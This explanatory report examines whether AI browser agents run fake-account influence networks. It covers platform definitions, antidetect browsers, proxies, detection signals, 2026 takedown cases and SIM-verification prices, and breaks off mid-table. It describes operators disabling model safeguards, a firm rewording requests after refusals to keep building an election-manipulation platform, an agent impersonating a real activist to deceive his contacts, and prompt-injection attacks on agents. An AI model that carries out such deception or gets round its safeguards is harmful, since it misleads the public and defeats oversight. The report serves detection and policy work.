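# Browser Agents and Fake-Account Networks: Costs, Evidence and Detection

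## What are fake-account operations made of, and what would a browser agent change?

A fake-account operation is a group of online accounts that one person or organisation, the operator, controls and presents as belonging to separate people. The operator may want to sway an election, promote a product or find victims for a scam. These operations have long needed three things: labour to do the clicking and typing, browser profiles that make one machine look like many, and internet addresses that do not all trace back to the same place. Operators have used hired workers, simple programs or both for the labour. A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking and typing in a real browser. It could take over the labour.

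### Deception and coordination, whatever the content

A deceptive network of this kind is usually called coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), a term from the rules of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It means a network of accounts working together to mislead people about who is behind them. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) emphasises false identities and coordination, and the company removes such networks regardless of what they post and whether they are foreign or domestic. By Meta's count, CIB networks from 81 countries have targeted at least 135 countries.

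Fact-checking would let through most of what these campaigns share, which is the practical reason for ignoring content. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then Meta's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that most of this material is not provably false. Much of it would be acceptable political talk if real supporters had posted it.

The definition has widened since then. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, has two tiers. Inauthentic behaviour is complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, Pages or groups under the same control, with the goal of deceiving Meta or its users or of evading enforcement. It becomes CIB when it is particularly sophisticated, false identities are central to it, and its operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required that the network primarily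 seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition, so a network with a purely commercial aim could qualify under the current wording.

Spam is hard to distinguish from CIB by the number of accounts involved, because spammers also coordinate. Meta's *Spam* policy covers content meant to deceive, mislead or overwhelm users in order to inflate its viewership. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes the case of one actor who spreads deceptive content through several accounts, and gives financial gain as the typical motive. Spam and CIB differ in how they use the accounts. A spammer mainly needs reach, while a CIB network needs its audience to believe in people who do not exist. Fraudsters use accounts to take money, credentials or data. All three can draw on the same stock of fake accounts, so much of the evidence about how operators build accounts comes from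 investigations of scams.

Many people run several accounts without deceiving anyone. *Authenticity* (2025), a policy of X (formerly Twitter), allows up to ten accounts if each has a different purpose. Its examples include a brand with separate accounts in English, Spanish and French, a person with a pseudonymous account for a hobby, and a social-media manager who runs accounts for clients. X forbids using several accounts to push the same posts or hashtags, but it expressly allows real people to coordinate in support of a cause. These are a company's terms, not the law, but they mean that several accounts on one laptop give a platform little more than a reason to look further.

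### The life of an account

Meta's Fraud Attack Chain divides a scam into five stages. Scammers organise people, devices and means of payment; prepare accounts and web domains; contact targets; extract money or data; and then launder the proceeds, recycle what they can and close accounts for the next cycle. An individual account in such an operation is created, aged, used, and then lost or resold.

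The first defence against fake accounts is the sign-up process. Meta's spam rules forbid creating accounts at very high frequency, whether by hand or by program, and X limits how many accounts a user can attach to a phone number. Accounts registered in bulk also tend to share patterns that no single sign-up would reveal. Meta's investigators found more than 575,000 accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, partly because a program appeared to have generated the names without regard for how Hindi works. An operator can avoid sign-up by breaking into someone else's account.

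The next step is ageing, which means creating an account in advance and leaving it idle so that it looks old when an operator uses or sells it. Defenders cannot judge a dormant account by its behaviour, because it posts nothing and befriends nobody. Meta instead looked at what the accounts had in common in their structure and language. It believes one group created the Pakistani accounts for another to use, although it could not rule out a single operator doing both. If the groups are separate, the people who make the accounts need not know anything about the campaign that uses them.

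Once an account starts to post, follow and send messages, the platform has far more evidence about it and can compare it with other accounts to see whether they are acting together. X locks accounts with suspicious levels of activity until the holder supplies more information, such as a phone number, or solves a puzzle. It can also keep an account's posts out of search results and recommendations, or suspend the account.

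Suspending an account doesn't stop the operation behind it. Operators come back with new accounts or repurpose old ones. X reserves the right to suspend any account it believes the same person runs, regardless of when it was opened, but to enforce this rule it has to link those accounts to the suspended one. Both companies also ban the sale of accounts, but a sale can take place where neither can see it, and the platform then sees only that the account is being used on an unfamiliar machine. Many websites already check for this because account theft causes it too. *Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice, called risk-based authentication, in which a site compares the current browser with those the account used before.

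### What a false profile and a borrowed address conceal

That comparison relies on the browser fingerprint, the set of device and browser details, such as time zone, screen resolution and installed fonts, that a website can read and use to recognise a visitor. Twenty accounts on one laptop would ordinarily have much the same fingerprint. An antidetect profile is a browser profile that reports altered device details, so that accounts run from one machine seem to come from many. Fingerprint's *How to detect anti-detect browsers* (2026) says a single operator can run hundreds of isolated profiles. Fingerprint sells detection and has an interest in the threat looking large, but Kalantari and colleagues examined a range of antidetect browsers and found one that could manage thousands of profiles.

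People can have legitimate reasons to alter a fingerprint, because advertisers and data brokers use fingerprints too. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 255 papers on web tracking, reports that 92% of webpages have at least one third-party tracker. It also cites a 2022 measurement which found that trackers on at least 1,150 of the 30,000 most popular sites used fingerprints to restore cookies that users had deleted. Someone who masks device details to stop this is protecting their privacy. ShieldLabs, another detection company, lists software testing, security research and keeping different lines of work separate as other reasons.

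A residential proxy service replaces a customer's IP address with a household's by sending the customer's traffic through somebody else's home internet connection, sometimes without the householder's knowledge. Adex's *How Anti-Detect Browsers Build Fake Digital Identities* (2026) explains that the traffic then looks like a real person in a real location, which helps it avoid the suspicion that data-centre traffic can attract. Companies use the same services to check how their adverts and prices appear in other regions, and researchers use them to measure what websites show in different countries.

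The two tools complement each other, because a site could still link accounts through a shared address if only their devices were disguised, or through a shared machine if only their addresses were. Neither tool affects how the accounts behave once they are logged in, which is up to the worker.

### How a browser agent works

A browser agent combines a large language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text, with ordinary software, called the harness, that connects the model to a browser. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, describe a loop in which the agent observes the page, reasons about the next step, selects an action, carries it out and uses the result in the next round. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a question on a gardening forum. In the first round, the agent sees a list of threads and picks one. The harness clicks on it, the page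 changes, and the agent reads the question. The agent then types a reply, submits it and checks whether it has appeared on the page. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), the loop ends when the agent finishes the task, cannot make progress or decides to stop.

Browser agents read pages in different ways. Some read page code, usually the Document Object Model, which is the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's markup. Others read the accessibility tree, a leaner description of labels and roles made for screen readers. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, explains that the harness attaches an identifier to every element, the model outputs the identifier of the element to click, and the harness performs the click. An agent that reads screenshots has to work out the coordinates at which to click or type. Many agents combine these inputs. *Building Browser Agents*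 (2025) describes a system that works mainly from the accessibility tree and takes a screenshot when the tree leaves something out.

The choice between screenshots and page code affects how the agent looks to the website. A screenshot agent may have to scroll to find a button lower down the page. An agent that reads page code can sometimes find the same button without scrolling because, as Kang and colleagues point out, the code includes parts of the page that are off the screen or hidden from human visitors. The system in *Building Browser Agents* can fill dozens of fields in a single action, while a person would fill them one by one.

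Current agents can do routine work on a website. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) gave seven agents three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and finding a forum thread, reading it and writing a long reply. They ran 1,000 trials for each agent. All seven agents completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes, although one needed up to ten for the flight. The forum task is close to what a worker on a fake-account network does all day. But the researchers built the site to observe visitors, not to block them, so the result doesn't show how the agents would perform on a platform that was trying to stop them.

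### Scripts, agents and hired workers

Fake-account operations have long used automation, and the older kind is the fixed script, a list of recorded steps that a program repeats. Its weakness is well known from software testing, where engineers use scripts to check that their own sites still work. According to *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), these scripts break mostly because a site has rearranged the page or changed the labels the script uses to find an element, even though the function itself is still there. A redesign that a person would hardly notice can stop the script from working.

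An agent looks at the page again in each round, so it can search for the "post" button if it has moved. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports a website-testing agent that recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a fixed script, though nobody was changing the site to keep the agent out. The difference between agents and scripts is also smaller than this result suggests, because engineers have built scripts that repair their own broken steps, and an agent that stores procedures for later use can call up one that no longer applies. Agents also cost more to run repeatedly. In the testing system, the cost of the language model rose in proportion to the number of tests, whereas a script costs almost nothing to run again.

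An agent's advantages over a hired worker are different, because a worker can already handle website redesigns and surprises but needs wages, sleep and supervision. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) use the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation as their example of a human-driven campaign. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The researchers think the case shows how human labour constrains a campaign's cost, speed and ability to experiment and adjust. They forecast that groups of agents with lasting identities and memory will loosen these constraints, but as of August 2026 Meta had not yet seen hostile actors use agents extensively at scale.

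Hired workers still have some advantages over browser agents. An agent sometimes mistakes an advert for an instruction from its operator, which a person would not do. When Iqbal planted malicious instructions in 1,091 real webpages, 73.1% of the attacks got past the planning stage of a conventional agent. A less obvious advantage is that a hired worker types and moves the pointer like a human. An operator who replaces the worker with software has to imitate this behaviour or do without it.

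### Four classes of signal

Platforms use four broad kinds of evidence to find fake accounts. One is network signals, which come from the internet address and the connection. Kang and colleagues explain that programs differ in how they set up an encrypted connection, so a site can check whether a visitor that presents itself as an ordinary browser connects like one. The address alone is a poor guide to agents because some of them, as Wang and colleagues note, run in a common browser on the user's own computer and use the home connection without a proxy.

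A device signal is evidence from the browser fingerprint and from contradictions within it. Kalantari and colleagues built a tool that compares the browser a visitor claims to be using with the features that browser displays, and ran it for four and a half months at a large financial company. It flagged 897 of more than 205,000 sessions. Thieves used 2% of the flagged sessions to take over an account within 72 hours, compared with 0.43% of all sessions. Flagged sessions were thus more than four times as likely to be used for a takeover, but 98% of them led to no known takeover in that time, so a flag justifies a further check but is a bad basis for an automatic ban. The tool also targets cruder disguises, and other methods are needed to detect an antidetect profile that reproduces a whole browser environment.

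A behavioural signal is evidence from how a visitor types, scrolls, moves the pointer and paces a visit. Kang and colleagues cite work by Crichton and others on more than 150,000 users, who lost 78 to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session. Such records might help a platform detect agents, but they also raise a privacy concern because they can identify human users.

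Even a perfect test for agents would not identify fake-account networks, because an agent may be doing something legitimate, such as booking a flight for its owner. Wang and colleagues describe much of today's AI traffic as benign. Some of it comes from signed agents, which are browser agents that identify themselves to websites with a cryptographic signature. Signing is voluntary, so an operator who wants to avoid detection can decline to do it.

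The coordination signal is evidence that several accounts share an origin, a controller, a timetable or a purpose. According to Schroeder and colleagues, the usual method is to look for accounts whose activity is so similar that chance is an unlikely explanation. Shared equipment can also be evidence of coordination. Meta found that a small number of devices were behind a disproportionate share of a gift-card fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, whose accounts were supposedly spread over many countries. Of the four classes, coordination is the most directly relevant to Meta's definition of CIB. But genuine grassroots campaigns also produce bursts of similar posts, and Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to vary their wording and timing enough to escape detectors that look for synchrony.

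An operator who replaces workers with browser agents keeps the same machines and borrowed addresses. The behavioural evidence no longer comes from people, and the coordination may be harder to detect. If software can do the workers' job, which of these four kinds of signal still reveals an operation?

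## Are browser agents already running fake-account networks?

AI agents have already run fake accounts, according to US officials and to a company that says it was doing research. But the published reports on these cases do not say that the agents used a browser. In most of the other operations that platforms and AI companies exposed in 2026, AI wrote posts or comments while people or ordinary software ran the accounts.

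The phrase "AI-powered" can describe any of four levels of automation:

1. AI writes the posts, and a person or a script publishes them.
2. AI writes the software that runs the accounts. Once the software works, it may not need a model at all.
3. The software calls a model whenever it needs a post or a comment, but fixed code does the publishing.
4. A browser agent operates the accounts.

Only a level-four agent takes over a hired worker's entire job. One operation can use several levels at once, and a higher level doesn't make it more harmful or successful. The level does affect what an AI company can see. If its model only helps write the control software, the company sees the programming but not what the accounts do. If the software calls the model for every comment, the company sees every request.

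### AI writes the posts

Operators now routinely use AI for writing. Meta identified some form of generative AI in every covert influence network it described in August 2026, and it considers this a meaningful shift from a year earlier. A network counts even if its only use of AI was a generated profile photo. Two of the nine short case studies don't mention AI, so a reader can't tell what those operators used it for.

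A Kenyan case shows that this level needs little automation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one person asked the company's model, Claude, for batches of exactly 50 tweets written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Some praised the energy secretary for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart ahead of the 2027 election. The person had chosen the messages beforehand and used the same template to promote retail brands. In several sessions Claude added a button that copied all the tweets, which suggests that somebody pasted them in by hand, but Anthropic doesn't say who posted them or how.

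AI can also invent the people that fake accounts claim to belong to. A Russian network made up a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and staffed it with analysts and journalists who did not exist. Meta calls them "full-stack synthetic personas". Each had an AI-generated profile photo, videos of the same invented face speaking to the camera, and supporting material such as a biography or research articles. Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* describes the institute as the more sophisticated part of the operation because it looked like a credible research organisation. These personas would be harder for a reader to recognise as fake than an account with a stolen photo. Meta doesn't say that AI ran their accounts.

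In another of Meta's cases, a network used language models to write articles for fake local news sites and an older kind of automation to distribute content. Meta linked the network to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria. One group of its accounts posted links to the articles. Different accounts in another group posted identical messages in very quick succession, which Meta took as a sign of scripting. A language model could easily have varied the wording, so the operator had apparently not connected the models to the posting system.

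Some operators prepare material for accounts that may never go live. Anthropic banned a customer that was building a surveillance platform, apparently for a commercial intelligence firm, and found more than 255 synthetic social media accounts in the project. Claude had written posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic suspects the customer was stockpiling fake accounts but found no sign anyone had used them.

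### AI writes the control software

Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, covered one "influence-as-a-service" network, a business that runs influence campaigns for paying clients. Its September 2026 report covers nine influence cases, and several involve firms of this kind. One of these firms, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia and sold access to it.

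The platform combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records so that users could tailor messages about race, religion and royalty to each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards to control these accounts and track the likes and views they produced. The software made new accounts look established before using them, and a user could set the number of artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

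Anthropic writes that the company used Claude to "engineer and run" the network, but most of the functions it describes are those of ordinary control software. Anthropic doesn't say whether a model made any decisions once the accounts were live, or whether the software reached X through a browser. The software also sent news articles to a model for rewriting and published the results on a fake news site, so that part belongs at level three.

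The company presented the product as a defence against disinformation and pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. When Claude refused some of its requests, the company negotiated milder wording and kept building the product.

### Software that calls a model

Meta's clearest example of level three is a commercial operation based in Israel. The operators connected their software to an AI platform's API, which lets one program send requests to another, and used it to produce comments in bulk. Clusters of automated fake accounts left these comments on the network's main accounts, which posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and political activists. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". The comments made the main accounts' posts look popular so that the platforms would show them to more people.

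Meta removed a network of 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Pages. It believes the operation worked for several clients. The network criticised candidates in France's 2026 municipal elections, spread anti-government messages in Iran and Angola, and posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon. A small cluster of accounts targeted New York's mayoral campaign. The comments were relevant to the posts above them, which a script using a fixed set of phrases couldn't keep up for long. Meta attributes the posting to automation but doesn't say what kind.

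A person working alone in Bangladesh automated production further with a custom program. Each run prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories favoured the Awami League, which has been out of power since the uprising of July 2024, and were meant for rural supporters with limited literacy. Other software converted the stories to audio and video. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which would take 100 runs of the program.

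This operation used a second script to upload the videos through YouTube's API on a schedule set well in advance, so it didn't need a browser to publish there. The 29 accounts the operator rotated through were Claude accounts, not fake people on social media. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels and profiles but couldn't identify all the channels involved, so the size of the network, if there was one, is unknown.

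The largest set of AI personas in Anthropic's report was part of a fraud. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with profiles that Claude operated, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. Roughly one profile in four belonged to a real person. The studio paid these people to do what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users on social media, so that customers would believe the other profiles were real too.

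The dating case shows that a model can keep up thousands of conversations at once, but it is a poor guide to what would happen on Facebook or X, because the studio owned the apps and could decide which profiles to admit. An operator on those platforms has to get every account past their defences and keep it from being removed.

### An agent that impersonated an activist

One of Anthropic's influence cases falls between levels three and four. The company linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Those involved used a shared AI agent platform, where each workspace had its own long-term memory files. Over time they added approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. The agent could therefore keep producing content without a person directing each session.

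The operators used this agent to impersonate a real activist. They had it clone his Telegram account and read roughly 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and they told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

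Here the agent kept up an identity and replied to messages as they came in, which is a large part of what a hired worker does. But the operation also had many human staff. At least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media, a committee approved content, and managers reviewed it. Anthropic doesn't explain how the agent's messages reached Telegram or whether a person checked them first. It also doesn't say whether the agent had any part in the operation's automated Instagram accounts, which posted on coordinated schedules.

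### Agents in charge of whole networks

The main evidence for agents running entire networks is a New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). It reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel built agents on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. Anonymous US officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating their messages. They added that in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

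*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer version of the same article, traces one campaign to IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. A US security official said the company's agents created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's national elections. The accounts posted content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

IntelEye denies that it runs influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company was studying how people could misuse models with weak safeguards so that it could improve detection. According to the Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), Sellek said that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational. The agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success.

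Sellek disputes the purpose of the work but not the method. His company built the system, so his statement is more useful than an outsider's guess about whether an agent was used. He and the US official disagree about where the accounts came from. If IntelEye bought them, its agents ran the accounts but didn't create them. Nine in ten of the accounts were unusable, for reasons the Post doesn't give, so having agents was not enough to produce a working network of 10,000.

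It is less clear whether agents ran the Iranian campaign. The Times's sources say agents generated the accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and shared memes and anti-Republican views. The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's August report describes an Iranian network that behaved the same way and had 79,400 Instagram followers, so the two are very probably the same. But Meta found only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. It says some of the content was AI-generated and doesn't mention agents.

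The two descriptions may differ because Meta didn't know about the agents or left them out, or because the campaign had more accounts on other platforms. The officials may also have used "agent" to mean something more modest. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the number of accounts alone doesn't show that the operators needed an agent. The Times gives even less detail about the Chinese campaign.

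A few weeks before the Times article, Meta published its assessment that hostile actors had not yet deployed agents "extensively at scale". It thought human, technical and organisational bottlenecks were still holding back full automation. But it found several networks, including the Israel-based commenting operation, experimenting with software that automatically creates and distributes AI content.

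The Times investigation is compatible with this assessment. Its sources called the campaigns crude, and the only one with a known number of working agent-run accounts had about 1,000. Meta's wording doesn't rule out experiments of that size. The company also describes defenders' current advantage as "likely not indefinite".

None of the influence campaigns that Meta, Anthropic and the Times describe is a documented case of a browser agent running a network of fake accounts. The Times defines agents as bots that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. Such a bot could control an account through a browser, a phone app or a direct connection to the platform, and the Times doesn't say which. IntelEye's accounts would reach level four only if its agents used a browser.

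Some people who misuse AI already have browser agents. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods who combined Claude with browser automation agents to collect prices from online marketplaces. The same report describes other criminals and state-linked hackers who let groups of agents work for hours or days, with very little supervision, to break into computer systems. Operators of fake accounts could therefore obtain agents that work for long periods on their own. They may have found scripts and API calls good enough, as the YouTube uploader in Bangladesh apparently did, or they may be using browser agents and no one has documented it.

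### Size and reach

The number of accounts in an operation is a poor measure of how many people it reached. To indicate reach, Meta reports follower counts and Anthropic uses the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further.

| Operation | Level | Size | Reported reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
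| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Batches of 50 posts; number of accounts unknown | Category One | Anthropic |
| Russian fake think tank | 1 | 15 accounts and 9 Pages | About 200 Page followers and 200 Instagram followers | Meta |
| Election platform for Malaysia | 2, partly 3 | About 1,000 X accounts | Category Two | Anthropic |
| Israel-based commenting operation | 3 | 1,259 accounts and 4 Pages | About 32,500 Page followers and 248,000 Instagram followers | Meta |
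| False news in Bangladesh | 3 | One person; number of social media accounts unknown | Category Three | Anthropic |
| Impersonated Iranian activist | Between 3 and 4 | A cloned Telegram account and networks on Instagram | Category Two | Anthropic |
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | 1 on Meta's evidence; higher if agents ran them | 35 accounts | About 79,400 Instagram followers | Meta |
| IntelEye's agents | 4 if they used a browser | About 1,000 working accounts | Little success, according to the company | The Jerusalem Post |

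The Israel-based operation had the largest following in the table. Its own fake accounts could make up at most about 0.5% of its Instagram followers. The rest were not necessarily interested readers, since some could have been other people's fake accounts and a follower may never see a post. Meta doesn't estimate how many real people the comments brought in.

An operation could also build a large following without much automation. Meta removed a network from France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, that had only 14 accounts and 24 Pages, but about 184,200 accounts followed the Pages. The operators had spent around $21,400 on advertising, compared with $100 for the Israel-based network, and first attracted people with patriotic adverts that avoided politics. Meta mentions no AI in only this case study and one other.

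The Breakout Scale has a different weakness, since an operation can reach Category Three without evidence of an audience. The Bangladeshi operation is in that category because videos matching its output appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures, and the platform was partly meant to manufacture likes and views.

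Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The main exceptions went out through established media. One Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to help produce daily content for a radio station that already had listeners, so the operator didn't need fake accounts to reach them. Anthropic put that operation in Category Four, above every fake-account network in the table.

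Low reach doesn't prove that AI-run accounts can't persuade people. Anthropic sometimes stops an operation before it has had time to attract an audience, so the operations it reports will tend to look weaker than those that survive. An account may also influence people who don't follow it. The Burke Institute network had very few followers on Facebook and Instagram, but Ynet reports that the same campaign promoted a Telegram channel with about 20,000 subscribers. It isn't clear how many of them the campaign brought in.

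### What takedown reports can show

Companies can report only the operations they catch, and they choose which of those to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. The number of published cases at each level therefore does not show how common that level is. Routine networks that depend on hired workers are also less likely to appear in a report about AI misuse.

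Meta believes its defences still work, and points out that it found the networks in its August report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and analysis of the connections between accounts. This shows that these methods can catch operations that use AI, but not what share they catch, because any network that defeated them would be missing from the evidence.

AI companies and platforms also see different parts of an operation. Anthropic may see an operator plan a campaign and write its material before anything is posted, but once the campaign goes live, the company has to rely on public information and other companies' data. Meta sees the accounts, their connections and their followers, but may not directly see the tools behind them. In the Bangladesh case, Anthropic knew how the operator produced the stories but not where all of them ended up. Meta identified the accounts that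 were posting in the Iranian case, but gave few details of how the operators produced the content.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they know. Meta found the Burke Institute network after reviewing information from OpenAI, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI reported that someone it had dealt with before was active again. Sharing works only if an AI company has seen the operator. Operators who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no record with the model's developer. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told the Times that no company can shut such a system down.

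The campaigns in the Times article used models of this kind, so agents that run whole networks may be the least likely to appear in AI companies' reports. Their absence from Anthropic's influence cases is only weak evidence that they are rare. The alternative source is anonymous officials, but outsiders can't inspect what those officials saw.

Different investigators may also be describing the same operation, so adding up cases from several reports could count it twice. The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) examines BlackCore, an Israeli influence-for-hire company that news reports have linked to campaigns around the French municipal elections. The researchers also found that BlackCore had trained government employees in Angola, in a course that included launching a supervised influence operation. The Israel-based commenting network that Meta reported targeted Angola and France, including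 the same municipal elections. But Meta doesn't name the company responsible, and shared targets aren't enough to show that it was BlackCore.

To establish that a browser agent had run a network, investigators would need evidence from the operator's side, such as the agent's logs, a seized computer or a statement from someone who built the system. Sellek's statement comes closest, but in the published excerpts he doesn't explain how his company's agents connected to the platforms.

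## What does a fake account cost, and which costs do agents lower?

An operator who uses browser agents still has to pay for accounts, disguised browsers and borrowed IP addresses. The cost of a working account is hard to tell from a price list. Only about one in ten of the accounts that IntelEye said it bought were operational, so each working account cost the company about ten times the price it paid per account.

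### The price of a phone verification

Many platforms send a new user a code by text message, to check that a person with a phone is signing up. An operator who wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand codes, which some companies sell. These companies keep large stocks of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers, receive the code and pass it on to the buyer.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks prices in this market. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) explains how researchers led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek built it. They found 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of these at a time and keeps others in reserve. For more than 500 platforms, it records the asking price and the number of verifications on offer in each country, but not how many the vendors sold.

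Dek and colleagues analysed a year of this data, from July 2024 to July 2025, in *Science*. One verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. They attributed the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo identification rules.

A verification can cost much less than the SIM card behind it, because one card can be used to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. According to Dek, vendors recover the cost of the card by selling verifications for the apps in highest demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and then profit from all the others.

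Dek also thinks that expensive SIM cards probably suppress malicious activity. The national averages fit that idea but don't prove it, because an operator can often register accounts in a cheaper country. Roozenbeek gives the example of a Facebook account that posts about American elections without most users noticing that it was registered in Russia. On a platform where users can't see where an account was registered, the price that matters to an operator is the lowest in any country.

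Unlike other platforms, messaging apps show the phone number, which reveals its country. Verifications for them also cost more. They averaged $1.02 globally for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.10 for X and Instagram.

The researchers looked at verification prices for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that people running influence operations were buying local phone numbers to pass as local. That is reasonable, since prices rose on the apps where a local number matters most, but prices alone don't show who the buyers were. The increases were also small. At the global average price, a 12% rise adds about $107 to the cost of a thousand Telegram verifications, which is unlikely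 to deter anyone with a campaign budget.

The live index's prices aren't directly comparable with the study's averages. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* describes a selection of five vendors, rather than the study's four, and gives a typical price of around 50 cents per verification. It weights its averages by the number of verifications on offer, so prices with more stock behind them count for more. Since the study, Russia has banned third-party registrations, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, so the eight-cent figure is out of date.

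A police case in India provides prices from outside the index. *Ahmedabad Cyber Police bust ‘Boss Scam’ ring, exposing 4,500 SIM cards* (Singh, 2026) reports that one supplier sold about 21,000 codes for shopping and gaming services over roughly five years, for around 100 rupees (about a dollar) each. He also sold some 900 WhatsApp codes for about 250 rupees each, so WhatsApp codes cost more here too. Police say he worked as a sales agent for phone companies and misused customers' biometric data to activate extra numbers in their names. Identity rules may make SIM cards harder to get, but they can't do much to stop a sales agent who activates numbers with real customers' data.

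### What the price leaves out

A verification doesn't always produce an account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another. A buyer who had to pay for every failure would spend nearly five times the listed price per account with the first provider. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number, because many platforms now block virtual ones. Dek adds that some platforms ban the IP address after a failed registration, so the operator can lose that too.

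An account that passes verification starts with no history or friends, and someone has to give it a plausible name and photo. Ageing the account can take months, and it may need its own browser profile and IP address during that time. The platform may later ask for a phone number again.

The verification price also doesn't reflect how long the account will last. A ten-cent account that the platform closes within a day is useless to an operator who needs people to believe in it for a month. In an extreme case, Meta disabled the 575,000 mostly dormant accounts before they could begin contacting people, so their owners got nothing for the money and time they had spent. If each account had needed one verification at the index's average price for Meta, eight cents, the codes alone would have cost $46,000. Meta doesn't explain how the accounts passed sign-up, so the true cost could be quite different.

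### Fifty million accounts from one supplier

In October 2025, Latvian police worked with Austrian and Estonian authorities and the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust to shut down a service that supplied phone numbers from more than 80 countries. According to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025), the authorities arrested seven suspects and seized 40,000 SIM cards and 1,200 SIM boxes, which hold the cards and connect them to the phone network.

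The State Police of Latvia estimate that customers used the service to create about 50 million accounts, and report that its numbers worked for more than 160 online services (*Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*). The estimate works out to 1,250 accounts for every card seized, though the real average was probably lower because the service is likely to have used and discarded many other cards over the years. Even so, these figures help explain how a verification can sell for ten cents.

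At least 3,200 known victims lost nearly €5 million in total. That is about ten euro cents for each of the 50 million accounts, or roughly the price of a cheap verification. The true losses may be much higher, because the investigations centre on a few countries. But most of the accounts have no known victim, so the number of accounts a supplier creates is a bad measure of the harm they do. Neither agency reports whether verification prices rose after the service closed, but the Cambridge index collects the sort of data that could show whether they did.

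### The cost of keeping an account for a month

To see what agents change, it helps to put all these costs into one sum. The cost of an account-month, meaning one fake account kept working for one month, is:

*creation and ageing cost ÷ months the account survives + monthly upkeep + monthly labour*

Upkeep includes the antidetect profile and the residential proxy. Labour is the posting, replying and befriending, done by a hired worker or by an AI model the operator pays for.

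The numbers in this table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Creating and ageing an account costs $5, and upkeep costs $2 a month.

| Who does the work | Account survives | Creation and ageing, per month | Upkeep | Labour | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
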